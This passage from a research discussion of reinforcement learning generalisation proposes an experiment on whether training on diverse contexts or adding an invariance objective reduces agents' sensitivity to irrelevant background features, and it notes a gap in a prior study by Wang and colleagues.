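A fuller experiment would train four groups of agents, on few or many contexts and with or without an invariance objective, and report each group's training scores, test scores and sensitivity to swapping an irrelevant feature. If training on many contexts reduced that sensitivity even without the objective, diversity would be producing invariance. If test scores rose while sensitivity stayed the same, the broader coverage would be helping in some other way. Wang and colleagues came close to this design by training two methods on one, two and three backgrounds, but they compared returns and did not measure how much each policy's actions changed when only the background changed.
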